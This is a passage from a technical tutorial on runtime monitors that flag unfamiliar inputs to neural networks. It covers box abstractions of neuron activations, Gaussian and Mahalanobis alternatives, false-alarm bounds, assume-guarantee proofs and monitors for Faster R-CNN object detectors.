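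An exact match is usually too strict. A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible words, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. The monitor can therefore also accept words within a Hamming distance κ of a stored word, meaning those that differ from it in at most κ bits. With 40 neurons, each stored word allows at most 40 additional words for κ = 1 and 820 for κ = 2. This tolerance loses some of the dependencies that the patterns were meant to keep. In the two-neuron example, a monitor with κ = 1 accepts all four possible words, because each is within distance 1 of 00 or 11.

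Slight changes to an input can also flip bits and cause false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2021) addresses this by including a worst-case estimate of the neuron values when building the monitor. It also uses two bits per neuron instead of one, which gives four intervals. With cut points at 1, 3 and 5, the example monitor would also reject (50, 50), since no training value exceeds 5. However, the Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart the intervals are. If the four intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second interval to the third changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one.

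Olber and colleagues (2023) dropped the decision diagram. According to the tutorial, their version stores the training words as rows of a table on a graphics processor, compares a new word with all the rows in parallel and counts the bits that differ. It also handles convolutional layers by reducing each channel to its most important values and setting the threshold at a percentile of the data instead of zero. The tutorial calls it a state-of-the-art OoD detector for its time.

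### Gaussian intervals

Hashemi and colleagues (2021) returned to ranges but based them on averages instead of extremes. For neuron i with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ on the training data, the normal range is

[μᵢ − κσᵢ, μᵢ + κσᵢ]

and κ is now a number of standard deviations. The monitor counts the neurons outside their ranges and raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a limit.

Both neurons in the example have mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so with κ = 2 each range is about [0.17, 5.83]. These ranges accept (5.5, 5.5), which the tight box rejects. They also accept (4.5, 1.5), because the monitor still checks each neuron separately.

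A Gaussian interval is less sensitive than a box to a single extreme training value, since one outlier among thousands moves the mean and standard deviation only slightly. However, it can exclude some of the training data. With κ = 1, the ranges in the example would exclude four of the five training vectors.

If the values follow a Gaussian distribution, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean. The values of ReLU neurons often aren't Gaussian, because many are exactly zero. The tutorial therefore recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at least 8/9 of the values, about 89%, lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

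The limit on how many neurons may leave their range matters because a large layer gives many chances for a false alarm. Suppose 84 independent neurons each leave their range for 0.27% of normal inputs. At least one neuron will be out of range for about 20% of normal inputs, but more than two will be out of range for only about 0.2%. Allowing two violations would therefore remove nearly all these false alarms.

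This tolerance does not preserve dependencies between neurons. If two neurons stay within their own ranges but form a combination never seen in training, the monitor counts no violation for them. A tolerated violation can also be of any size. With one violation allowed, the example monitor accepts (3, 9) and would accept (3, 900) too.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class and measured how far a new vector lies from the class mean, relative to the spread of the data in that direction:

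D(v) = √( (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) )

Here μ is the mean vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. The vectors with D(v) ≤ κ form an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

For two neurons with correlation r, write z₁ and z₂ for their distances from the mean in standard deviations. The formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

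The middle term accounts for the dependency between the two neurons. When r is positive, this term reduces the distance if both neurons deviate in the same direction and increases it if they deviate in opposite directions.

In the example, each neuron has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1.6, so r = 0.8. The vector (4.5, 1.5) is about 1.06 standard deviations from the mean on each neuron, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3.35 because the deviations are in opposite directions. The vector (5.5, 5.5) is farther from the mean on each neuron, at 1.77 standard deviations, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.86 because both deviations are in the same direction.

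The table compares the verdicts for five new vectors. The Gaussian intervals and the Mahalanobis ellipse both use κ = 2.

| Vector | Tight box | On/off pattern, α = 3 | Gaussian intervals | Gaussian intervals, one violation allowed | Mahalanobis ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept (D = 0.75) |
| (4.5, 1.5) | accept | reject | accept | accept | reject (D = 3.35) |
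| (5.5, 5.5) | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept (D = 1.86) |
| (3, 9) | reject | reject | reject | accept | reject (D = 7.07) |
| (50, 50) | reject | accept | reject | reject | reject (D = 35.0) |

With the same κ, the ellipse always fits inside the Gaussian intervals, so it rejects every vector the intervals reject when no violations are allowed. It can also reject vectors that they accept, such as (4.5, 1.5). Splitting the training vectors into two clusters would let boxes reject this vector too, because it lies outside both [1, 2] × [1, 2] and [3, 5] × [3, 5].

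The ellipse captures only linear dependencies between pairs of neurons. If a class forms two separate clusters, the mean can lie in the empty space between them, and a vector at the mean has a distance of zero. A union of boxes handles this case better because it can exclude that space.

The covariance matrix also needs more data than a list of ranges. For 84 neurons, it has 3,570 distinct entries, compared with 168 bounds for a box. Inverting it can be numerically unstable, especially when some neurons hardly vary or are almost perfectly correlated.

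In *Monitizer*, a paper on a tool that tunes and compares monitors, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) report severe numerical instability in two monitors based on Mahalanobis distance. On a GPU, both monitors separated MNIST digits from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 100%, but on a CPU they scored 46% and 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The neuron values differed by at most about a millionth between the two machines. Azeem and colleagues trace the problem to a library function for estimating the covariance, whose output could change by up to 10,000 in response to these small differences.

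### Balls and octagons

A ball accepts every vector within a fixed distance of a centre. It doesn't capture dependencies between neurons, and it works badly when their scales differ. If the second neuron in the example had values ten times as large, a ball around the mean would need a radius of about 20 to contain the training data. That ball would also accept vectors in which the first neuron is about 20 units from its mean, although its training values stayed within 2 units of it. Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective for this reason.

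An octagon is a box that also bounds the sum vᵢ + vⱼ and the difference vᵢ − vⱼ for each pair of neurons. In the example, the sums range from 3 to 9 and the differences from −1 to 1. The vector (4.5, 1.5) has a difference of 3, so the octagon rejects it.

Octagons capture pairwise dependencies best when the two neurons vary by similar amounts. Multiplying the second neuron's values by ten turns the rejected vector into (4.5, 15). The training differences now range from −46 to −8 and the sums from 12 to 54, so the octagon accepts the vector. The Mahalanobis distance would not change, because the covariance matrix adjusts for scale.

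An octagon for d neurons has 2d² bounds, compared with 2d for a box, so 40 neurons need 3,200 bounds instead of 80. If both shapes enclose the same clusters, the octagon lies inside the box, so it catches at least as many unknown inputs but also raises at least as many false alarms.

Henzinger and colleagues compared balls, octagons and boxes at the second-to-last layer of their MNIST networks, and also tested a monitor with boxes at four layers. The four-layer boxes detected more than the octagons, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds rather than 121. An engineer with limited computing time may therefore gain more by monitoring extra layers than by tracking pairs of neurons in one layer. Because the boxes covered four layers and the octagons only one, the comparison doesn't show that a box is the better shape for a given layer.

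General polyhedra are more flexible than boxes and can bound any weighted sum of neuron values. Wu and colleagues looked at polyhedra and zonotopes, a symmetric kind of polyhedron, in a preliminary study. They kept boxes because a monitor has to store its shapes, test membership and resize them efficiently.

### Boxes for wrong predictions

Wu and colleagues keep the box shape and add the second set of boxes described earlier, built from the network's wrong predictions. The name "resolution boxes" comes from the grid used to estimate their coverage.

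Their worked example has two neurons and six training inputs that the network assigns to class 1. Rounded to two decimals, the feature vectors are:

| Prediction | Feature vectors |
|---|---|
| Correct | (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16), (0.69, 0.61), (0.79, 0.71) |
| Wrong | (0.29, 0.28), (0.39, 0.38) |

A single box around the correct vectors, [0.08, 0.79] × [0.06, 0.71], also contains both wrong ones. An ordinary box monitor would therefore accept a new vector at (0.34, 0.33), right between the two known mistakes. With the second set of boxes, the verdict is "uncertain", because the vector lies in both a box for correct vectors and a box for wrong ones.

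Wu and colleagues instead split the correct vectors into a lower and an upper pair and draw a box around each. These two smaller boxes leave out the region of the mistakes, so the monitor rejects (0.34, 0.33). It also rejects (0.58, 0.56), the vector of a new input that the network assigns to class 1. A single box would have accepted both vectors.

The boxes for wrong predictions can only turn an "accept" into an "uncertain", since the monitor already rejects everything outside the boxes for correct predictions. A "reject" can mean that the input resembles a known mistake or that it resembles nothing in the training data. The boxes contain enough information to distinguish these cases, which could help an engineer investigating the alarm, but the algorithm returns "reject" for both.

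The second set also depends on the network making enough mistakes. The MNIST network in their tests classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves only about 144 wrong predictions spread over ten digits. Boxes built from so few vectors cover few of the ways the network could fail, so the absence of uncertain verdicts is little evidence that the network is safe.

An engineer can use the monitor's verdicts to tell when a box is the wrong shape. Suppose the engineer has reduced the uncertain verdicts to zero and then makes the clusters smaller. If the monitor now catches more unknown inputs but also rejects more known ones, boxes cannot separate the two groups well. Wu and colleagues suggest checking whether another shape would separate them better or whether the network mixes the groups at the monitored layer.

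### Box monitors among current detectors

Most current detectors for classifiers are post-hoc, meaning they work with a trained network and leave its weights unchanged. Box monitors are also post-hoc, but they come from formal methods research, and machine learning comparisons often leave them out.

The Monitizer tool of Azeem and colleagues includes both traditions. Its 19 monitors include the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues and the Gaussian intervals of Hashemi and colleagues. In one test, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors on a network trained on MNIST, using random search to look for settings that rejected CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of the MNIST digits. Energy, one of the four, computes a score from all the logits. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input that raises the confidence of the predicted class.

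| Monitor | Digits accepted | KMNIST rejected | Fashion-MNIST rejected | SVHN rejected | CIFAR-10 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 91% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Gaussian intervals | 71% | 91% | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| Energy | 97% | 31% | 51% | 38% | 17% |
| ODIN | 83% | 15% | 14% | 0% | 2% |

Here the box monitor rejected 9% of the digits but almost none of the unknown images, which is worse than rejecting 9% of all images at random. The settings are a more likely cause than the box shape. Wu and colleagues greatly reduced the misses on Fashion-MNIST by making the clusters smaller. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors for KMNIST instead, the box monitor beat the other three on noisy and distorted digits, except those with inverted colours.

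The table does not show which of the four methods is best, because they accept different shares of the digits. The Gaussian intervals detect by far the most unknown images, but they also raise false alarms on 29% of the digits.

AUROC would avoid this problem, but Azeem and colleagues left the box monitor out of their AUROC comparison because it has no single threshold. The distance that Lukina and colleagues defined, which measures how far a box would have to stretch, could supply one. In the AUROC comparison, the Gaussian monitor scores 6% on CIFAR-10 images, even though the tuned version rejects 99% of them. An AUROC this far below 50% means that the score separates the CIFAR-10 images from the known data but ranks them in the wrong order. Azeem and colleagues could not test the box monitor with CIFAR-10 as the known data because the monitor ran out of memory.

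*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares its own detector with 11 others on larger networks. None of these detectors is a box monitor. One of the 11, RMDS++, uses the Mahalanobis++ method (Mueller and Hein, 2025). RMDS++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian distributions, and it corrects each class distance with a second Gaussian fitted to all the classes together.

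The Vendi Novelty Score measures how much a new input would increase the diversity of a class. It also scales the feature vectors to length 1. If the rows of X are the N scaled vectors of one class, the diversity is

VS = 1 / Tr(ρ²), with ρ = XᵀX / N

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way and m if they are spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. The novelty of an input for that class is the increase in log VS when its vector joins the others. To save time, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction of each class, so the score depends on how closely the new vector lines up with it. They then combine the scores of the most likely classes, weighted by the network's own probabilities.

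Both methods use the proportions between all the neurons, which a box does not capture. But scaling removes the overall size of the vector, so (50, 50) and (4, 4) become identical, while a tight box separates them.

The next table gives the average FPR95 over several OoD datasets for four of the detectors. The ImageNet figures are also averages over three networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
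|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37% | 57% | 60% |
| Distance to nearest training vectors | 28% | 56% | 53% |
| RMDS++ | 29% | 54% | 45% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 27% | 53% | 39% |

Even the best of these misses many unknown images. On ImageNet, the Vendi Novelty Score accepts 13% of the images in the easiest OoD set and 76% in the hardest, where the unknown classes closely resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, plain softmax confidence does slightly better, accepting 59% of the unknown images, compared with 60% for the Vendi Novelty Score.

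The score needs very little training data. Its average AUROC was 89.0% with 1% of the ImageNet training images, compared with 88.6% with the full set. A small sample can estimate a main direction well because it is a kind of average, whereas box bounds are extremes and keep moving outwards with more data.

The Vendi Novelty Score can be roughly compared with boxes using the monitor of Yahiaoui and colleagues, which counts the values outside the best-fitting box. The table compares the monitor's AUROC, with the penultimate and last three convolutional layers, to averages for the Vendi Novelty Score.

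| Monitor | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of values outside the box | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 94.1% | 91.2% | 82.7% | 81.4% |

These figures come from separate papers, so differences in the networks or the OoD images may explain some of the gaps. They suggest that a graded box monitor can compete with recent detectors on far OoD images but falls behind on near ones when there are many classes. The figures do not apply to the original yes-or-no monitor.

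Another option is to train a second network to recognize failures from the first one's activations. In principle, such a monitor can learn any dependency between neurons. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) describes a monitor that takes activations from five points in a ResNet-50 and analyses them as signals. The test was to separate correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with no new classes and no box monitor for comparison. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of the three monitors did no better than guessing. Training also required examples of failures, including distorted and deliberately manipulated images, whereas a box monitor needs only known data.

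## What a box monitor guarantees

A box monitor's rule is simple enough that engineers can prove properties of the monitor. Some of these proofs depend only on how the monitor is built, while others also require an assumption about future inputs that no test can fully confirm.

### Inputs that the monitor never rejects

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. The first is that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it. This holds because a tight box contains every feature vector in its cluster, and the network produces the same feature vector each time it receives the same input. Widening the boxes does not affect this property.

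The proposition doesn't cover training inputs that the engineer dropped because the network misclassified them. The monitor may reject those inputs, and it should, since the predictions are wrong.

Every alarm therefore comes from a feature vector that was not in the data used to build the boxes. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka point out the same property for on/off patterns, where any pattern their monitor reports as unseen really is unseen. They call this a "sure guarantee", in contrast to the probabilistic guarantees of statistical machine learning, and argue that it makes the monitor easier to certify.

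A box monitor guarantees very little. Almost every new photograph of a known object produces a feature vector that did not occur in training, and most of these photographs are harmless. An engineer wants to know how often the monitor will reject them.

### Converged boxes

The second proposition settles this for an ideal case. Henzinger and colleagues call the boxes converged if no further input of a known class would enlarge them. A monitor with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction. To see why, suppose the network correctly assigns a new input to class A. Adding the input's feature vector to the data for class A would not enlarge the boxes, so one of them must already contain it.

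Every rejection is then justified, in the sense that the input does not belong to the predicted class. It may still belong to another known class, as when the network mistakes a 4 for a 9. The proposition does not cover accepted inputs, so acceptance does not prove that an input belongs to a known class.

Nobody can confirm convergence from finite data, because the definition covers every possible input of the known classes. A test on m fresh inputs supports only a weaker claim. If the boxes accept a share R of known inputs, the chance that they accept all m independent test inputs is Rᵐ. An engineer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the share is at least R therefore needs

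m = ln 0.05 / ln R

fresh inputs without a single rejection. The same formula appears in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), which builds on a 1942 result by Wilks and applies it to regions of a network's input space. With 10,000 test inputs, R is 0.9997, so the boxes could still reject 0.03% of known inputs. For a camera that takes ten frames per second, that would be about 11 false alarms an hour.

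In practice, boxes may never converge. If a neuron's values vary continuously, the next value always has some chance of being more extreme than all the earlier ones. Very wide boxes converge immediately but detect hardly anything, so convergence alone does not make a monitor good.

Henzinger and colleagues also use convergence to diagnose false alarms. Each false alarm shows that the boxes have not converged. If the rejected vector lies just outside a box, the box is too tight and the engineer can widen it. If it lies far outside, the network has processed a known kind of input in a way that never occurred in training, and the engineer needs more data.

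### A bound on false alarms

An engineer can bound the false-alarm rate of boxes that have not converged. Suppose the engineer builds one box from n feature vectors of a class, and a new vector of that class arrives. The bound holds if the n + 1 vectors are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change any probabilities. Independent samples from the same distribution are exchangeable.

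For a single neuron, the fresh value leaves the range only if it is higher or lower than all n earlier values. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that the fresh value is higher than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). The same bound holds for the lowest, so the probability that the fresh value leaves the range is at most 2/(n + 1).

A box with d neurons rejects the vector if any neuron leaves its range. The probability of this is at most the sum of the d separate probabilities:

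P(false alarm) ≤ 2d / (n + 1)

The table gives the bound for a layer of 1,024 neurons. It also gives the false-alarm rate for two extreme cases with continuous values, one where all the neurons vary independently and one where they are all copies of each other.

| Vectors in the box | 2d/(n + 1) | False alarms, independent neurons | False alarms, identical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.2 | 99.996% | 1.0% |
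| 1,000 | 2.05 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.205 | 18.5% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 0.0205 | 2.0% | 0.002% |

With 10,000 vectors, the monitor rejects at most about 20% of normal inputs. With 200, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the rejection rate. If the neurons were independent, a box built from 200 vectors would accept only about one normal input in 28,000. To lower the bound to 1%, the engineer would need about 205,000 vectors for a single box.

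If the neurons' values are continuous, 10.2 is the average number of neurons that leave their range on a normal input, regardless of how the neurons are correlated. Boxes built from small clusters therefore need to be enlarged, or the monitor needs a rule that tolerates some violations. Counting violations, as Yahiaoui and colleagues do, helps a monitor work with clusters as small as theirs, which average about 71 images when a class has 5,000.

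If a class of m vectors is split into k clusters whose borders are fixed in advance, the same argument gives a bound of 2dk/(m + 1), which grows in proportion to k. For 10,000 vectors, the bound is about 0.2 with one box, but again above 10 with 50 boxes.

In practice, engineers choose the clusters using the same vectors they use to build the boxes. This breaks exchangeability, because a fresh vector had no influence on the cluster borders. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the clusters on half of the data and building the boxes on the other half. The figures also do not account for the chance that a vector outside its own cluster's box lies in another box of the same class, which would make false alarms rarer.

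Ties also make them rarer. A ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero, so once it has been zero for one vector in the box, no later value can fall below the neuron's range. If this holds for every neuron, the bound halves to about 10% for 10,000 vectors. Correlation between neurons can reduce the rate much further, as the last column of the table shows.

A more serious problem is that the rate can exceed the bound when engineers build the boxes from the network's own training set, as they usually do. A network often responds differently to the images it was trained on than to new ones. The CIFAR-10 networks of Henzinger and colleagues, for example, classified 99% of their training images correctly but only 71 to 95% of the test images. New feature vectors are then not exchangeable with those used to build the boxes, and more of them may fall outside. Henzinger and colleagues say that the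 monitor does not have to use the network's training set, so an engineer with enough data can avoid the problem by building the boxes from separate images.

### Proving that accepted inputs cannot cause certain outputs

Boxes can also help prove that a network never gives certain dangerous outputs. Cheng and colleagues originally built their monitor for this purpose, for the Audi network, which reads a camera image and suggests the car's next waypoint and orientation.

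A proof that starts from the image has two problems. The network is too large for existing methods, and most combinations of pixel values are not pictures of roads. When every pixel can take any value, a search for counterexamples always finds ones that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without any texture.

Cheng and colleagues therefore start from the monitored layer. Let r(v) be the output that the remaining layers compute from a feature vector v, and let U be the set of unsafe outputs. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues states the verification question in this form: is there a vector v with

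aᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, and r(v) in U?

If no such vector exists, no input whose feature vector lies in the box can produce an unsafe output. The proof assumes that the vector lies in the box, and the monitor checks this assumption at runtime. This approach is called assume-guarantee verification.

For a small example, suppose a steering network has two neurons at its monitored layer and then computes

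s = v₁ − v₂ + 1

where a positive s means steering right and a negative s means steering left. All the training images show roads that bend right. They give the feature vectors (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 4), for which s is 2, 1, 1 and 2. The tight box is [2, 5] × [1, 4].

The lowest s in the box is −1, at (2, 4), where v₁ is smallest and v₂ is largest. If hard left means s below −2, this proves that the network never steers hard left for any input that the monitor accepts. It does not prove that the network never steers left, because the box contains (2, 4), where s is negative.

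The proof fails because the box is too coarse and includes (2, 4), which resembles no training vector. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues sometimes dealt with this by also recording the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. In the example, v₂ − v₁ ranges from −1 to 0. Adding this condition gives s ≥ 1, which proves that the network always steers right. The monitor must then also check the difference at runtime.

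The proof and the monitor must use the same bounds. If the engineer later widens each range by 1 to reduce false alarms, the box becomes [1, 6] × [0, 5] and the lowest s falls to −3, so the proof about steering hard left no longer holds.

In real networks, the remaining layers contain many ReLU neurons, so checking one corner of the box is not enough. Cheng and colleagues expressed the question as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem that software can solve exactly for such layers.

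They also had to restrict the proof to certain scenes, since steering left is wrong only if the road bends right. Because nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, they trained a small classifier to recognize such scenes from the monitored layer and added its output to the conditions on v. The proof does not cover right-hand bends that the classifier misses. If γ is the probability that an input shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

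Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network would not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove the same for driving straight ahead, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason.

An assume-guarantee proof also covers unknown objects. If an image of a sofa on the road produces a feature vector inside the box, the monitor does not flag it, but the network still cannot give any of the outputs that the proof excludes. It may still give an unsafe output that the proof allows, such as a waypoint straight through the sofa, which could be a normal output for an empty road.

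### Keeping the monitor silent near training inputs

The first proposition covers an exact copy of a training input but not a copy with slightly different lighting. Cheng encountered this limitation on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images. Small changes in the light during the day caused false alarms, and widening the boxes with validation data did not solve the problem.

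Cheng's provably robust construction replaces each training vector with a range. The engineer chooses a maximum perturbation Δ, and an algorithm computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron over all inputs that differ from the training input by at most Δ in each value. The box must contain all these ranges. The perturbation can apply to the values at an earlier layer instead of the input.

The two-neuron network from *Outside the Box* shows the calculation. Its first hidden neuron is n₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂). For the training input (0.5, 0.5), its value is 0.30. With Δ = 0.1, both inputs can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest value of n₁ is then −0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the highest is 0.40. Doing this for every training input of class A changes its box from

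[0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]

to

[0.20, 0.62] × [0.36, 0.60]

The network's weights determine how much the box widens, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a buffer for each neuron. But the box is now more than seven times as large and can let through more unknown inputs. In a deeper network, the simplest method can make the ranges much wider than necessary, because it passes only a range for each neuron from layer to layer and ignores how the neurons vary together. Cheng mentions two more precise methods, zonotopes and star sets, but uses the simple one.

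The construction guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within Δ of the new one. This holds for a monitor with one set of boxes for all the training data, but it can fail if each class has its own boxes, because a small perturbation may change the predicted class. In the example, moving the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) changes the prediction from A to B. The new feature vector, (0.20, 0.42), lies in the widened box for A but outside the widened box for B, which is [0, 0.14] × [0.18, 0.48], so the monitor raises an alarm. This alarm violates the guarantee, although it is useful if the change of class is a mistake.

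On the race track, the robust construction reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten frames per second, that would be a drop from 223 false alarms an hour to 45. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no exact rates and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some other monitors in the test raised no false alarms but gave very few warnings at all.

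The guarantee does not cover ordinary new images. Two photographs of the same car from different angles differ by far more than any useful Δ, so the false-alarm rate on new images still has to be measured.

### Conformal guarantees from held-out data

The bound 2d/(n + 1) grows with the number of monitored neurons, d. Conformal prediction avoids this by setting the alarm threshold on in-distribution inputs that were not used to train the network or build the boxes.

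It needs a monitor with a graded score, such as the number of values outside the best-fitting box or the factor by which a box would have to stretch to contain the vector. Write s for the score of a new input and s₁, …, sₘ for the scores of m held-out inputs. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores sⱼ ≥ s) / (m + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ α. If the new ID input is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the false-alarm rate is at most α. The proof is the one used above for a single neuron, with the score in place of the neuron's value. The number of neurons and clusters no longer matters.

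With 999 held-out inputs and α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm if the new score is higher than the tenth-highest held-out score. If that tenth-highest score is a stretch factor of 1.3, the engineer stretches all the boxes by 30%. The effect of this enlargement on false alarms is then known. Using α = 1% requires at least 99 held-out inputs, because with fewer the p-value cannot be as low as 1%.

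The held-out inputs must be separate from the data used to build the boxes. A tight box contains every vector used to build it, so a threshold based on those vectors would leave the boxes at their original size.

The guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets the engineer might have drawn. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) examine how much the false-alarm rate varies from set to set. For continuous scores, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (m + 1)α rounded down. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 1%, for example, about one set in twenty would give a rate above 1.6%. Novello and colleagues confirmed the distribution with 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images. For safety-critical uses, they recommend a stricter p-value, which keeps the rate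 below the chosen level for a specified proportion of possible held-out sets, such as 90%.

A monitor with an acceptable average false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms on some groups of inputs. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) studied this for detected objects in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. The "box" in their title is the rectangle that a detector draws around an object, and their score is a Mahalanobis distance. They grouped detections by size and by whether the rectangle touches the edge of the image. On the driving dataset BDD100K, they used a single threshold meant to reject 5% of known objects, but it rejected between 0% and 36.6% of them, depending on the group. When they compared each detection only with known objects from its own group, the range narrowed to between 2.6% and 5.8%.

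The measured rates support the method better than the conformal proof does. The proof does not strictly apply, because the held-out objects in that test came from images the detector had trained on. Lee and colleagues also treat objects in the same image as independent, although those objects share a scene and a camera.

Consecutive video frames have a similar problem, and even a low false-alarm rate per frame adds up. At a rate of 1%, with independent frames, a monitor has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 frames. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead bounds the chance of a false alarm over a robot's whole run. Its monitor computes a failure score at every step and compares it with a time-varying threshold set from the scores of successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the same kind of bound for another robot monitor and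 states that it holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A car's first drive in fog breaks this condition, so its monitor may raise false alarms much more often than the bound allows.

None of these methods uses boxes of neuron values, but the calculation works with any score. It does not limit the share of unknown inputs that a monitor wrongly accepts. With the threshold set to reject 5% of known objects, Lee and colleagues' monitor accepted 14% to 44% of the detections on unknown objects, depending on the datasets.

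Bounding a monitor's miss rate requires examples of what it should catch. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) has such examples because its monitor warns pilots of a known kind of danger. It calibrates the p-value on 50 unsafe runs, and in tests on 500 runs, the share of unsafe runs without a timely alert stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 examples, that limit cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 2%. An engineer could do the same for a box monitor with a sample of unknown objects, but the bound would apply only to objects drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

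## Box monitors inside object detectors

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, so its monitor checks one feature vector. An object detector may report twenty objects in the same image, each with its own class and position. A box monitor for a detector therefore needs a separate feature vector for each object, which Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, already computes.

### How Faster R-CNN works

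Ren and colleagues introduced Faster R-CNN in 2015. It first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region.

1. The backbone, a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, turns the image into a feature map. The map keeps the layout of the image, so an object at the top left affects the values at the top left.
2. A small network scans the feature map and proposes rectangles that might contain an object of any kind. The detector keeps about 1,000 of these region proposals.
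3. For each proposal, the detector cuts the matching region out of the feature map and resamples it to a fixed grid, usually 7 × 7. Two fully connected layers turn the grid into a feature vector with 1,024 values.
4. From this vector, the detector computes a probability for each known class and for "background", along with a correction to the rectangle's position and size.

Most proposals contain only background. The detector drops these, removes duplicates of the same object and reports each remaining detection whose confidence is high enough. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the largest class probability had to exceed 0.57 on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and 0.40 on the driving dataset BDD100K.

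Unlike a plain classifier, an object detector has a background class, which lets it ignore an unknown object. But it often detects the object as a known class instead. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Faster R-CNN detected a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. A confident detection of a known class where there is only an OoD object is called a hallucination, and a monitor in a detector is meant to remove such detections.

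### Why the monitor judges each detection

Suppose a street scene contains ten cars and a sofa, and the detector labels the sofa as a car. A monitor that checks the feature vector of each detection can reject only the sofa, whereas one that accepts or rejects the whole image must either accept the sofa or discard ten correct detections.

Some monitors instead check whether the whole scene in an image is unfamiliar. In *Situation Monitor*, Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) duplicated the final layers of DINO-DETR, a transformer-based detector, and trained the two copies to agree on the position and size of real objects and to disagree elsewhere. At runtime, the monitor averages the disagreement over all predictions in the image, and a high average marks the scene as unfamiliar. If the detector was trained on the driving dataset KITTI, the monitor should accept street scenes from other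 driving datasets and reject indoor scenes.

Qutub and colleagues call the other driving datasets "near OoD", so their term covers known classes seen through a different camera. New classes that resemble the old ones are harder for their monitor. In a test described in the supplement to *Situation Monitor*, it had difficulty flagging vans and trucks as new classes because they look like cars. An engineer could still use such a monitor to detect that a car has left the conditions it was built for.

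When a monitor judges each detection separately, every detection is another chance for a false alarm. Lee and colleagues counted 206,339 detections on the BDD100K validation images. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of images as 10,000, so an average image has about 21 detections. A monitor that accepts 95% of known objects then raises about one false alarm per image. If the detections were independent and every image had 21 of them, about two thirds of the images would have at least one false alarm.

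A monitor of this kind also never sees an object that the detector failed to propose.

### How BAM builds its boxes

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, fitted a box monitor to Faster R-CNN. The name stands for "box abstraction monitor". BAM leaves the detector's weights and architecture unchanged, and an engineer builds it in four steps:

1. Run the detector on known data and collect the 1,024-value feature vectors of the objects, separately for each class.
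2. Divide each class into clusters with k-means. A target density ties the number of clusters to the number of vectors.
3. Draw a tight box around each cluster.
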